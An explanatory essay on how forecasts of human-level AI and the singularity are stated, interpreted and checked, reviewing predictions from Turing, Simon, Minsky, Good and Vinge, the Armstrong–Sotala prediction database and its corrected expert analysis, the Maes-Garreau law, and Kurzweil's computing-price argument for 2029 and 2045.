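# How Dates for Human-Level AI and Human–Machine Merger Are Forecast, Read and Checked

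## What a predicted date claims

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Since 1950, computer scientists, futurists, survey teams, forecasting platforms and the heads of AI companies have published dates for AGI, and a few have also predicted when human minds will merge with machines. Their dates range from years already past to the next century. The public mostly sees these forecasts as single years in headlines.

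A year alone leaves out which event the forecaster meant and how likely she thought it was to happen by then. Comparing the years two people name therefore doesn't show whether they agree about the technology, even if the years are identical or decades apart.

### Five events under two names

Journalists, and sometimes researchers, use "AGI" and "the singularity" for at least five different events, none of which guarantees the next: a machine passes a Turing test, machines match people on cognitive tasks, machines can do every job, machines far surpass people, and people merge with machines.

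Machines have already passed the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment with nearly 500 participants. Interrogators chatted with a person and a language model side by side, for five minutes or, in a replication, fifteen, and then had to pick the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it what sort of character to play, but only 36 percent of the time without that prompt. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since the models won partly by making the mistakes a person would make. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the model to struggle with the language and local culture. Of 36 final verdicts,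 judges got 17 right and 16 wrong and left 3 undecided, about what guessing would give.

GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a text chat but could not do most people's jobs. A machine that outperformed every engineer and accountant might still fail a Turing test within a minute because it answered too fast and too well, or because it would not claim to be human.

Matching people on cognitive tasks is a vaguer target. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, lists eight definitions of AGI. OpenAI's founding charter defines it by performance on most economically valuable work. Some forecasters set a higher bar, requiring AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten abilities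 from the psychology of human intelligence, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Ethan Mollick's standard, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He grants that this leaves out most actual jobs, and he judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there.

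Surveys of AI researchers have asked about two milestones that cover every job, including nursing and plumbing. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in the wording quoted by Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Full automation of labor arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, Sarma and colleagues report, the median answers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, although one might expect similar dates because an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks.

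A machine that can do a job may not yet be used to do it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products and workplaces use it, and when it measurably affects the economy. American factories took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity to show productivity gains across whole sectors. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the gap may well be shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 can both be right.

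Superintelligence, AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain, needs a separate date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a fast transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, taking minutes to days, from a slow one taking decades to centuries. Those who expect a fast transition think AI will take over AI research and speed it up. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more even after AI can do all of that research. To derive a date for superintelligence from a date for AGI, a forecaster must assume how fast the transition will be. Superintelligence could also arrive before every job is automated, if AI improved quickly inside a laboratory and the rest of the economy was slow to adopt it.

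Merger would join human brains to computing hardware so that the two think as one system, or would transfer a mind to a machine. It depends on neuroscience, surgery and people willing to undergo it, and AI could surpass everyone at everything without being connected to any brain. Copying a mind could also come before human-level AI and lead to it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites a plan to build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. "The singularity" is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. Some who use the term think only of machines improving machines, but the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who gives 2029 as the date when AI will pass the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity, has merger in mind.

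### What a year can stand for

Suppose a forecaster has settled on one definition of AGI. She gives it a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029. She spreads the other 50 percent evenly across 2030 to 2054, at 2 percent a year.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
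| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
| 2029 | 12% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2054 | 2% each year | rises to 100% |

Her prediction is the whole table, not any single date taken from it. Her modal year, the single year she thinks most likely for AGI to arrive, is 2027, but she gives it only a 23 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year. Her median date, by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2029.

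The same table gives other dates without any change in her opinion. Her average date is about 2035, because the long tail of later years raises the average. A range that leaves a 10 percent chance at each end runs from the spring of 2027 to the end of 2049, and someone who wants one number may take the middle of that range, 2038. If asked for the latest date she finds plausible, she might say the end of 2049.

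People who say in conversation that they have "a two-year timeline" seldom specify which of these they mean. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* guesses that most mean the median, and notes that the average is undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. One can average over only the cases in which AGI does arrive, but the result then leaves out the chance that it doesn't. The median is still defined as long as the chance of "never" is below one half. For forecasts from computer models, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year and the median from a third date, the one a model produces when the modelers set every input to its median value. This date can differ significantly from the median of the model's own simulations.

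Actual forecasts are as lopsided as the invented one. Forethought's essay, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, though Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI arrives by then. The median is 2030, and the 80 percent range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology, has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away.

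Some dates are outer limits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". A reporter who gives Amodei's date as 2030 has mistaken his outer limit for his central estimate. A point prediction gives a year with no probability attached, so readers have to guess which kind of date it is. To let him and Sotala compare many forecasts, Armstrong reduced each to one year. He used the midpoint of any range and the 50 percent year if the forecaster gave one, and decided case by case whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. A year in a comparative chart may therefore be one that the forecaster never named.

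Academics may hope that readers will take a named year as a median, but Ord suspects that most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Newspapers can also mislead readers by mixing statistics. If a newspaper prints our forecaster's modal year this spring and her median next spring, it will seem to report a delay of two years or more, even though she has not changed her mind. Several newspapers made this sort of comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario whose team, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), thought its timing was close to the modal year.

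*AI risk timelines* (2026) argues for a much earlier headline date than any of these: the year by which the chance reaches 10 percent. It compares the situation to astronomers spotting an object with a 10 percent chance of being an alien spacecraft. Waiting for even odds before preparing would make little sense. For our forecaster, the 10 percent date is the spring of 2027. That date is useful for planning but describes her expectations poorly, so a headline would have to make clear which purpose it served.

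### Ways of producing a date

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend take a quantity that has changed steadily, such as computing power, and project when it will reach a level they think sufficient. Experts who rely on judgment alone name the date that seems right to them. Survey teams ask many experts the same questions and usually report the median answer. Crowd forecasting platforms combine the estimates of many volunteers or traders and reward accuracy. Quantitative modelers split the problem into inputs, such as the computation a brain performs and the falling price of chips, and calculate a range of dates from them. Scenario writers describe in detail one of many possible sequences of events, with a date for each event.

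In practice forecasters combine these methods, and all of them involve judgment. Someone extending a trend in computing power, for example, has to decide how much power AGI would need. Armstrong and Sotala make this point by distinguishing grind from insight. People are fairly good at estimating how long a known kind of work (grind) will take, and bad at estimating when someone will have a new idea (insight). Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. An argument that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed treats the whole problem as grind, and it holds only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often failed to show this.

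Models make such assumptions easier to see but no safer to rely on. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in estimates of the brain's efficiency can move a model's dates by decades. Each detail added to a scenario gives readers something definite to think through, but it also makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledges this trade-off in the AXRP interview.

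### Why checking is hard

To check a forecast, people need to agree on what would count as its coming true. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide this, ideally set before anyone knows the outcome. Public discussion of AGI mostly lacks them. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither specified a definition or a test. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the word's meaning has drifted since the time when only technical papers used it.

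Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below and plan for it, but the mist thickens gradually as they climb. They later agree that they were inside the cloud but can't say at which step they entered it. If AGI is like that, a forecaster could be broadly right even if no particular year marks AGI's arrival.

Exact criteria help, but they have to cover details such as the software used to run a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. If a question had asked whether any AI would pass 90 percent without specifying the software, both yes and no would have been defensible answers. Exact criteria also narrow what is being forecast.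 Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms, which need verifiable outcomes, end up choosing events that are easier to reach than the broad idea of AGI, and that this probably makes their dates earlier than those from surveys.

Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research finding that experts judge best when the problem repeats and feedback comes quickly. A weather forecaster has both conditions, but someone who in 2026 gives a median of 2050 for AGI may learn very little for two decades and will never get a second try at the same question. Forecasters can build a record by publishing interim predictions, for example about next year's test scores. This is worth doing, although Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. They add that forecasts can affect their own outcomes, since an optimistic date attracts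 money and talent and may speed up the work.

Even a clear outcome would not show whether a forecaster's probabilities for AGI were well calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred separate events a 20 percent chance, about twenty of them should occur. AGI, on any one definition, arrives for the first time only once. Our forecaster gave 2027, her most likely year, an 18 percent chance, and she gave a 77 percent chance that AGI would still not have arrived when that year ended. Its absence at the end of 2027 would therefore not refute her forecast, and its arrival that year would not prove she had unusual foresight. If it did arrive in 2027, a rival who had given that year 36 percent would have assigned twice her probability to what happened, which is some evidence of better judgment, but not much.

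A broad forecast is especially hard to prove wrong. Our forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, so if it hasn't arrived by then, the result is one she considered as likely as not. AGI would have to be still absent at the end of 2049 for the result to be one she had given only a 10% chance. A forecaster who is almost certain that AGI will arrive by 2030 takes a much greater risk of being wrong, and her forecast is much easier for others to test.

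## Predictions from 1950 to 2012 and the database that tested them

Nearly all of the earliest dates predicted for human-level AI have passed, so we can now say how far off they were. Critics tend to quote these predictions in a single line, and several read differently in the original.

### The early dates in their original wording

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with the guessing game now called the Turing test. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Turing reasoned that a digital computer with enough speed and memory can imitate any other, so all that remained was to supply the memory and write the program. He estimated the memory at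 about a billion binary digits and guessed that some sixty programmers could finish the work within the fifty years. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, he treated the problem as grind.

Home computers had about that much memory by 2000, but nobody had written the program. GPT-4.5, a model from 2025, met Turing's criterion in the UC San Diego experiment, even with its unprompted score of 36 percent, so his date was at most about 25 years too early. Turing's second forecast is harder to check. He expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Many people now speak that way, though others still contradict them.

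In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Computers of the time handled well-structured problems, for which someone could write down an exact procedure, but most of the problems managers face are ill-structured. Simon and Newell had helped write a program that used rules of thumb to discover proofs of theorems, much as a person might, and they concluded that machines could now begin on ill-structured problems too. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer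 programs.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Computers now prove important new theorems too, but none had done so by 1967. The music prediction can't be clearly judged, because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to approve, or how many. Conversable Economist carelessly cuts the psychology prediction short, so that theories will take the form of programs "or of qualitative statements", which would be true of almost any theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording, which ends "about the characteristics of computer programs". This bold claim drew heavy criticism from psychologists at the time.

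Simon never conceded much. In 1998 a computer scientist, William Rapaport, asked him for the source of the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon replied that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. One can agree with him about the direction of research, but only by ignoring the ten-year deadline.

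Simon's most famous prediction is broader. He wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and reprinted the line in a 1965 book, so critics put the deadline at either 1980 or 1985. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, thinks people exaggerate this prediction. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough terrain, unusual problems or face-to-face contact. He was applying the economist's principle of comparative advantage, by which people end up with the tasks where the machines' lead over them is smallest. So he was not predicting HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper at everything. But comparative advantage would divide up the work even if machines could do all of it, so his technical claim is still as sweeping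 as it sounds, and machines could do very little of that work in 1985.

The shortest of the famous dates may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives further reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, complained that it contained imaginary quotations and described a robot demonstration that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled that he had agreed at the time with his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest endorsement of that view Muehlhauser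 could find from Minsky dates from 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered in his own favor.

Minsky made optimistic predictions in his own publications. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, before they had, but because he said "may", his prediction was not false. In 1967 he wrote, without hedging, that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". On any ordinary reading of "generation", that deadline passed in the 1990s.

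I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, stated his uncertainty more carefully than the others. In 1959, Muehlhauser reports, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he changed his prediction to 1978. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a small lizard but only a million or so to shape the human form, so most of the difficulty must lie in matching the lizard. He expected that matching a baby, and then a baby Newton, would cost relatively little more. He estimated the cost at about half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten.

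Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that Muehlhauser dates to 1965, predicted a more capable machine, one that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build this ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his wording allowed for nearly even odds of failure, so this counts only mildly against him. By 1970 he expected the machine around 1994, give or take ten years, and it did not appear in that period either.

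Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because a forecast of "thirty years away" can be postponed indefinitely, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to the same schedule and wrote that people could use technology to "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, so enhanced people would count as well as machines. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online list of failed predictions, treats the prediction as having expired in 2023. That fits his thirty-year statement but omits his 2005–2030 range, which has four years left.

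### What other computer scientists expected

Simon, Minsky and Good were prominent but not typical, at least by the early 1970s. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent of those who answered said it would take 20 years or less to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. (The figures add to 101 because of rounding.) Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on AI timelines, puts the median answer at 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was a longer wait than the medians in almost all later surveys.

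The 1972 respondents who said 20 years or less had turned out to be wrong by 1992. The median answer has proved far more accurate. It was only a few years too early by Ethan Mollick's standard for AGI, which he thought the best AI had almost met in late 2026.

Some of this may be luck. The poll seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so someone who expected a 35-year wait may have chosen 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that Michie's article explains little about the method and leaves unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Michie wrote that such forecasts lacked an objective basis and that one could only record samples of opinion.

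Still, Grace counts 63 people who answered the question, and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the database that Armstrong and Sotala later used. A history built from famous quotations therefore leaves out most of the early forecasters whose views anyone recorded. It also overrepresents short timelines, because a researcher who expects a thinking machine in ten years has a reason to announce it, and a journalist has a reason to print it. A researcher who expects a long wait will probably write about something else, and Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no view on timing. When the bold predictions fail, people remember them as what "the experts" believed and discount later forecasts for an overconfidence that many of the earlier experts did not share.

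There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the poll. First, the field had had disappointments by 1972, including a 1966 report that led the US government to stop funding machine translation, so the respondents may have been more hopeful in 1960. Second, they may have had reason to sound cautious. *artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* is a history of ten researchers and industry figures, including Michie, who met in Italy in June 1972. It argues that their reluctance to discuss the effects of AI on society was disingenuous and partly due to threats to their funding. Whether the same worry affected anyone's answers to the poll is a guess. Similar caution appears in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which describes machines as "still remote" from human thought before asking experts to date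 particular products.

Some people had expressed doubts earlier. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a room-sized computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines outsmarting people was a long way off, if it ever came. He thought that tasks such as recognizing patterns might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function. In a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods then in use would not produce general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but came to think it was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons.

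*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares Dreyfus with the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field. Dreyfus turned out to be right and the scientists badly wrong, but this would have been hard to know at the time. By every reasonable measure the scientists should have been the more reliable guides, since they knew the machines and Dreyfus was a hostile outsider.

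### Ninety-five dates in one column

Getting beyond anecdotes requires collecting predictions systematically, including the ones nobody quotes. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Many gave no date, including some that declared AI impossible. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

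Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, partly by the rules for ranges and even-odds dates described in the previous section. For a group, he took the median expert's answer. If someone had predicted only a partial AI or only a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it, reasoning that the list held about as many of one as of the other.

These rules made the predictions comparable but removed some of their detail. They reduce Vinge's window to its midpoint, rounded down to 2017, a year he never singled out. They count Michie's poll as one entry, with the same weight as one person's remark. A prediction of a machine that can hold its own in five minutes of conversation can appear on the same chart as a prediction of a machine that surpasses every human genius.

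The predictions were widely scattered, with gaps of fifty years common and seven dates beyond 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this as strong evidence that experts do not predict AI well, since people drawing on real knowledge ought to agree more. That seems right, although part of the disagreement must come from combining predictions of different milestones.

The collection may also be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in a later, edited version and found that about 70 percent came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people who answered one blogger's interview questions in 2011 and 2012. The Singularity Institute had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. Collectors who knew more machine-learning researchers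 might have found quite different forecasts. For this reason, Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusions from patterns in the data, and the same caution applies to the results that follow.

### Always twenty years away

According to a popular joke, AI is always twenty years in the future. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough for a researcher's work to matter, but far enough away that she will have retired before anyone can hold the prediction against her.

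Armstrong and Sotala measured the number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it predicted. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 (39 percent) of the other 33. They saw a similar pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s.

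There is a cluster, but nearly two thirds of the predictions lie outside it. Armstrong and Sotala themselves call the expert result weak evidence. The joke also fits the early record poorly. Turing said fifty years, Simon and Newell gave their milestones ten, and the median answer in Michie's poll was fifty. The resemblance to failed predictions is based on only 15 cases.

A forecaster could honestly say "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 1990. Suppose that AI needs one more insight and that each year brings the same small chance of someone having it. Then the expected wait stays the same no matter how much time has passed, just as an old radioactive atom is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one. The repeated forecast becomes suspicious only if she also claims that the field is making steady progress toward the goal, because then the wait should shrink.

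### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging result was that experts and laymen predicted nearly the same distribution of dates. If years of work in the field made no difference to a person's forecast, there was little reason to ask AI researchers about timing. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column recording who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, for example by a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one of these was labelled "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, it marked predictions that rested on expert intuition without further reasons, whether the predictor was an expert or a layman relying on experts. The label applied to 62 predictions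 and not to the other 33, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that the column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

The comparison had therefore set experts who gave no reasons, and laymen who deferred to experts, against most laymen and the experts who did give reasons. Good, Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared on both sides because they had given reasons on some occasions but not others. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was classed as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert.

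Grace did not have time to reclassify all the predictors, but AI Impacts had already sorted them into four groups, and Armstrong used those groups to redo the analysis. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
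| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All together | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists now look the most optimistic and other AI researchers less so, while half of the remaining predictors expected to wait more than 75 years. Armstrong warns that the data are extremely sparse, but he still sees a tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the remaining predictors. The tendency is slight among other AI researchers, since almost as many of them chose dates beyond 75 years.

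Experts can disagree with laymen and still be wrong. People who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may be the reason they chose the field rather than a result of what they learned there. But their forecasts have held up better than the 2012 paper would have suggested. A 2010 prediction of AI in 10 to 25 years meant 2020 to 2035, and a prediction of more than 75 years meant after 2085. Given the state of AI at the end of 2026, the first forecast looks much better, even if the same optimism would have failed in 1960.

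After the correction, the predicted dates are still widely scattered, with a modest preference for the next couple of decades. The argument from the lack of feedback still holds, because it never depended on the spreadsheet. The correction did remove the evidence for the claim that expertise makes no difference.

### The hope of living to see it

Some critics think the dates have less to do with technology than with the fear of death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine made the best case for this in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that several of her male colleagues hoped to copy their minds into machines and live forever. They expected the first superhuman AI to work out how to do this almost at once so, by Kelly's account, they had to stay alive until then.

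In a 1993 talk, Maes took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such copying and plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Brooks recalls that the years matched for each of them. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed a similar hope while reporting on what Kelly calls the almost religious beliefs around the singularity. Kelly named a law after Maes and Garreau: most favorable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

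The likeness to religious prophecy that gave rise to the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds" goes beyond timing. In both cases, a single event is supposed to end the world as people know it and save those alive to see it from death. If the wish to be saved determines the predicted date, that date should depend on the predictor's age, because a thirty-year-old can wait fifty years for the event but a seventy-year-old needs it within ten or so.

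The data on human-level AI do not fit the idea that people predict it will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 percent, gave a date within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait, which is practically zero. If older people tended to predict shorter waits, the correlation would be strongly negative.

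Armstrong and Sotala's test is stricter than Kelly's law, which requires only that the date fall before the predictor's death. The looser version also has little support. Sotala also counted how many dates fell within a lifespan of 80 years, and found 31 that did and 34 that did not. Only half the singularity predictions Kelly found put the event within the predictor's lifetime, even though he assumed a lifespan of a hundred years. Even a clear majority would have proved little, because a forecaster of forty who says "twenty years" for any reason has named a date that she can expect to see.

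Kelly himself offers a less morbid explanation. People find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they set their predictions in the part of the future they can imagine. That would produce the same pattern even if no one hoped to be saved.

The charge of wishful dating may still hold for a narrower group of predictions. AI Impacts points out that copying a mind might keep someone alive, whereas human-level AI would not in itself do so, so wishful dating should show up most in predictions of copying or of the singularity. Maes plotted predictions of this kind, but she neither wrote up her talk nor kept the data, so nobody can check whether she had found a real pattern or a handful of colleagues of similar age.

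It describes the early forecasters poorly in any case. Turing was writing about a conversation game, and Simon about chess and management. Good began his article by declaring that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, a belief that would give him a motive to expect one early. But he was worried about mankind, and he later moved his date back. Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, which is not a comforting belief.

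Kurzweil fits the description much better. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passed. Asked whether anyone in the room would live for five hundred years, he said "Absolutely," and he plainly hopes to be among them. His hopes don't settle whether he is right, just as doctors still have to test a drug however badly a patient wants it to work. Comparing him to a prophet doesn't settle it either, since one could equally compare him to the engineers who expected powered flight. Whether his date is any good depends on the trends he derived it from.

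## Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor known for early work on speech and text recognition. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2005 he predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He has kept both dates since, and claims that 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 came true. He bases both dates on the falling price of computation, but he also had to assume that someone would produce the software by 2029 and decide how much computation amounts to a singularity.

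### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that technological progress in general accelerates because people use the best tools from each stage to build the next stage faster. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001.

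A year of progress is hard to define, but the price of computing can be measured. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, using 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Because the doubling time was shrinking, the growth was faster than ordinary exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same.

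He explains the pattern with a small model. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He next assumes that N, the amount people spend on computing, also grows exponentially, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N times V. The percentage growth rate of W then rises exponentially. The curve he fitted to the 49 machines has this form. It predicts that $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^t − 11) calculations per second, where t is the number of centuries since 1900. The formula gives the following values.

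| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 |
| 1950 | about 1 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ |
| 2045 | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ |

(10¹⁶ is a 1 followed by sixteen zeros.) Based on this curve, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains combined around 2049.

### How he reached 2029

For those comparisons, Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

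Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the computing needed to reproduce what one part of it does. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that matching the image processing in a small piece of the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, which suggests roughly 10¹⁴. Lloyd Watts, who built a working model of human hearing, needed 10¹¹ to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions that do this hold at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again suggests about 10¹⁴. A University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum suggested 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be safe. Copying a particular person's mind would take more, perhaps 10¹⁹, because the copy might have to reproduce individual neurons.

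If the price of computing halves every year, even a hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by less than seven years.

In 2005 a personal computer could do somewhat more than 10⁹ calculations a second, and Kurzweil's price trend had it reaching 10¹⁶ by 2025. He moved this date up to about 2020 by counting on specialized chips and the idle capacity of computers connected to the internet. He wrote that the software would take "about a decade longer", which puts the result at the end of the 2020s, in line with the date of 2029 he had already published in 1999.

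Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain science, with neuroscientists working out what each region of the brain does and engineers copying it. He argued that the design could not be hopelessly complicated, since the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, and only about half of that describes the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the argument. Brain scanner resolution and brain database size were both doubling about once a year, and he assumed that understanding would soon follow the data.

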